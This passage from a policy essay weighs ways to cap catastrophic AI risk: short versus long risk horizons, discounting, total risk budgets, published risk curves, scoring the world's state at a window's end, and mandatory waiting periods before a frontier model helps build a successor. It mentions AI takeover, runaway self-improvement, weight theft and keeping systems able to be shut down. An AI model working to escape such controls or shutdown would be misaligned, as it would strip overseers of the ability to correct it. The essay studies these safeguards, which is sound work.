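A one in a million chance therefore does little to restore Bostrom's figure in this scenario, though Ord's own best guess is much higher. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible at all and a 10% chance of getting that far, which together make the 1% in the table. *Extinction risk and longtermism* considers 5% or 10% reasonable for the chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival, which would make the gain 5 to 10 million lives. Both replies leave a very large value, but it depends on a hopeful claim about the future. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* pointed out that this changes the argument, because people who don't believe in superintelligence, or in any other technology that could end all the other risks, have no reason to accept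 that claim.

In a later comment, Thorstad added that the kind of safety matters as well as its probability. If the risk per century fell by a factor of ten thousand, from 20% to 0.002%, humanity could expect to last about 50,000 centuries, only 1/200 of Bostrom's ten million.

Thorstad is right that a reduction in total risk can depend on an enormous unstated assumption about later centuries, but the formula v × f / r also requires a value for later risk. Risk per period is the right measure of what people today can change, though the value of that change still depends on the total risk.

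### Whose lives the horizon counts

A ten-year risk limit counts a catastrophe in the ninth year but not one in the eleventh. A limit on the chance of a catastrophe ever happening gives every date the same weight, so it treats extinction next year and extinction in five hundred years as equally bad, even though only the first would kill the people alive now. Choosing either limit is partly a judgment about how much the people of each period matter.

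Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. One lowers the chance of a catastrophe five years from now by 1 percentage point. The other lowers the chance of a catastrophe a hundred years from now by 5 points. A limit on the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years favors the first policy, while a limit on the chance of it ever happening favors the second.

Between these extremes, economists often reduce the weight of later harms by a fixed percentage per year. At 1% a year, the near policy counts as 0.95 points and the distant one as 1.8. At 3%, they count as 0.86 and 0.25. The preferred policy changes from the distant one to the near one at about 1.7% a year. Two governments that agree on every probability could therefore choose different policies. Two governments that choose the same ten-year horizon may also have different reasons for it. One may care less about later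 generations, while the other cares about them just as much but doubts that anyone can forecast a century ahead. The second government should want a longer horizon as soon as the forecasts improve, but nobody can hold it to that unless it states its reason.

A risk limit also depends on how much weight later people are given. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) reviewed the safety case for particle colliders, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the chance was below two in 100 million. Kent replied that, with six billion people alive, this bound still allows an expected loss of up to 120 lives. To match existing policy on radiation, the chance would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even for someone who is tolerant of risk and gives no weight to future generations.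 Kent thought that counting future lives and including risk aversion could justify a limit many orders of magnitude lower.

No AI company could show that it meets Kent's limit, and nobody could test a figure that low. A cap of 1% a month is over a hundred trillion times as high. Supporters of the cap can answer that a collider is optional, whereas AI development will continue somewhere whatever one government does, so the risk with the cap should be compared with the risk without it. That is a reason to accept the cap as an improvement, but it doesn't make the remaining risk small by the standards of other technologies.

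### Budgets, curves and end-of-window scores

One remedy for slicing is to set a budget for the total risk. A government could decide that all AI companies together may run at most a 10% risk over five years. That is a cumulative hazard of 0.105, from which the government would subtract each month's assessed hazard. The company running at 0.9% a month would use up the budget in the twelfth month, but the switch to a safer design, with its 8.6% total, would fit within it. New companies would have to share the existing budget instead of getting their own.

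A total risk budget is hard to keep to once it runs out. Stopping all training would end the risk from new models, but existing models would still carry some. Companies might also rush to use the budget before their competitors did.

A deeper objection to a total risk budget is that once the world has survived the first two years, the risk of those years is over. A government that has used nine tenths of its budget faces the same future as one that has used none, provided their AI systems are alike, so it seems irrational for the first to be stricter. But a government that ignores past risk at every renewal can keep justifying one more month, with no limit on the total risk it takes. A budget is a commitment made in advance to stop, and its value depends on whether people keep that commitment when breaking it looks reasonable.

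Ord has proposed a constitution for humanity that would give each generation a smaller share of a finite risk budget than the one before. If the limit were 5% this century and halved every century after, the eventual probability of catastrophe would stay just under 10%. Thorstad doubts that generations could coordinate like this, because each would bear only a tiny part of the harm of extinction and none could punish later ones. A single careless generation could also ruin the plan. If the target were one in a million per century and one generation ran a 10% risk, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

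A milder remedy is for each company to publish its estimated risk for many horizons, such as the next month, year, decade and century, instead of just one. A company could then no longer report only the horizon that makes its risk look lowest. If the risk were merely delayed, the curve of probability against horizon would start rising later but reach the same level. The later parts of the curve would be very uncertain, and when two companies' curves cross, somebody would still have to decide which is worse.

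A regulator could turn the curve into several limits, such as 1% a month, 5% a year and 10% a decade. A company that ran a 1% risk every month would break the yearly limit in the sixth month. But the decade limit also resets when the period ends, and a 10% risk every decade comes to 65% over a century.

The remaining remedy is to score the state of the world when the period ends. Let W be the chance of a catastrophe within the window, and L the chance of one later, given that the world gets through the window. The total is

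W + (1 − W) × L

Suppose one plan has a 0.5% risk within the month and leaves a 10% risk afterward, for a total of 10.5%. Another has a 1.2% risk within the month but includes safety work that cuts the later risk to 5%, for a total of 6.1%. A monthly cap of 1% would allow only the first plan, even though the second has the lower total risk. Scoring the state at the end of the month rewards long-term safety research and penalizes a company that ends the month with its weights stolen or with a large stock of unused computing power.

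L is an eventual probability, so it has all the uncertainty that a short window was supposed to remove. A regulator could instead score things that auditors can observe, such as how secure the model weights are, how much computing power is available for a sudden advance, and whether anyone could still shut the systems down. These scores wouldn't combine into a probability, and companies would learn to score well without becoming safer. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues expected thresholds of every kind to have this problem (1.20). Even so, a rough score for the end of the period would correct the worst error of a monthly limit, which is giving no weight to anything after the month.

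### A waiting period with no risk figure

Governments can also limit AI development without estimating a probability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Among other measures, the essay proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable one. Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

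Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this wait inadequate and supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of Amodei's 60 to 90 days would total twelve to eighteen months. The AI Futures Project has suggested a stricter version that would let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

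A wait is easier to enforce than a risk cap. An auditor needs to know when a model finished training and whether anyone has used it for AI research. The second question takes some judgment, but far less than estimating the chance of a takeover. A fixed wait also gives officials less room to punish a company they dislike, which the group considers a danger of caps based on assessors' opinions. The wait slows development most if AI would otherwise improve itself very quickly, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to oppose it.

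But a company must wait the same 60 days before starting work on a successor whether its current model is harmless or very dangerous. Because the wait applies to each model, a company could also lose less time by training fewer models with larger jumps in capability between them, which might make each step riskier.

The benefit of a delay depends on how people use it. Anthropic also postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff into security and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This is evidence of useful work, but nobody has estimated how much it changed the probability of catastrophe. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, so the end of the delay depends on a condition as well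 as a date.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists other conditions that Amodei proposes: mandatory risk assessments, independent tests that could block a model, evaluators inside the companies, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the assessments but worries that a company could follow the wording of a rule requiring them while ignoring its purpose. If that happened, the waiting period might be the only part of the law that slowed the company.
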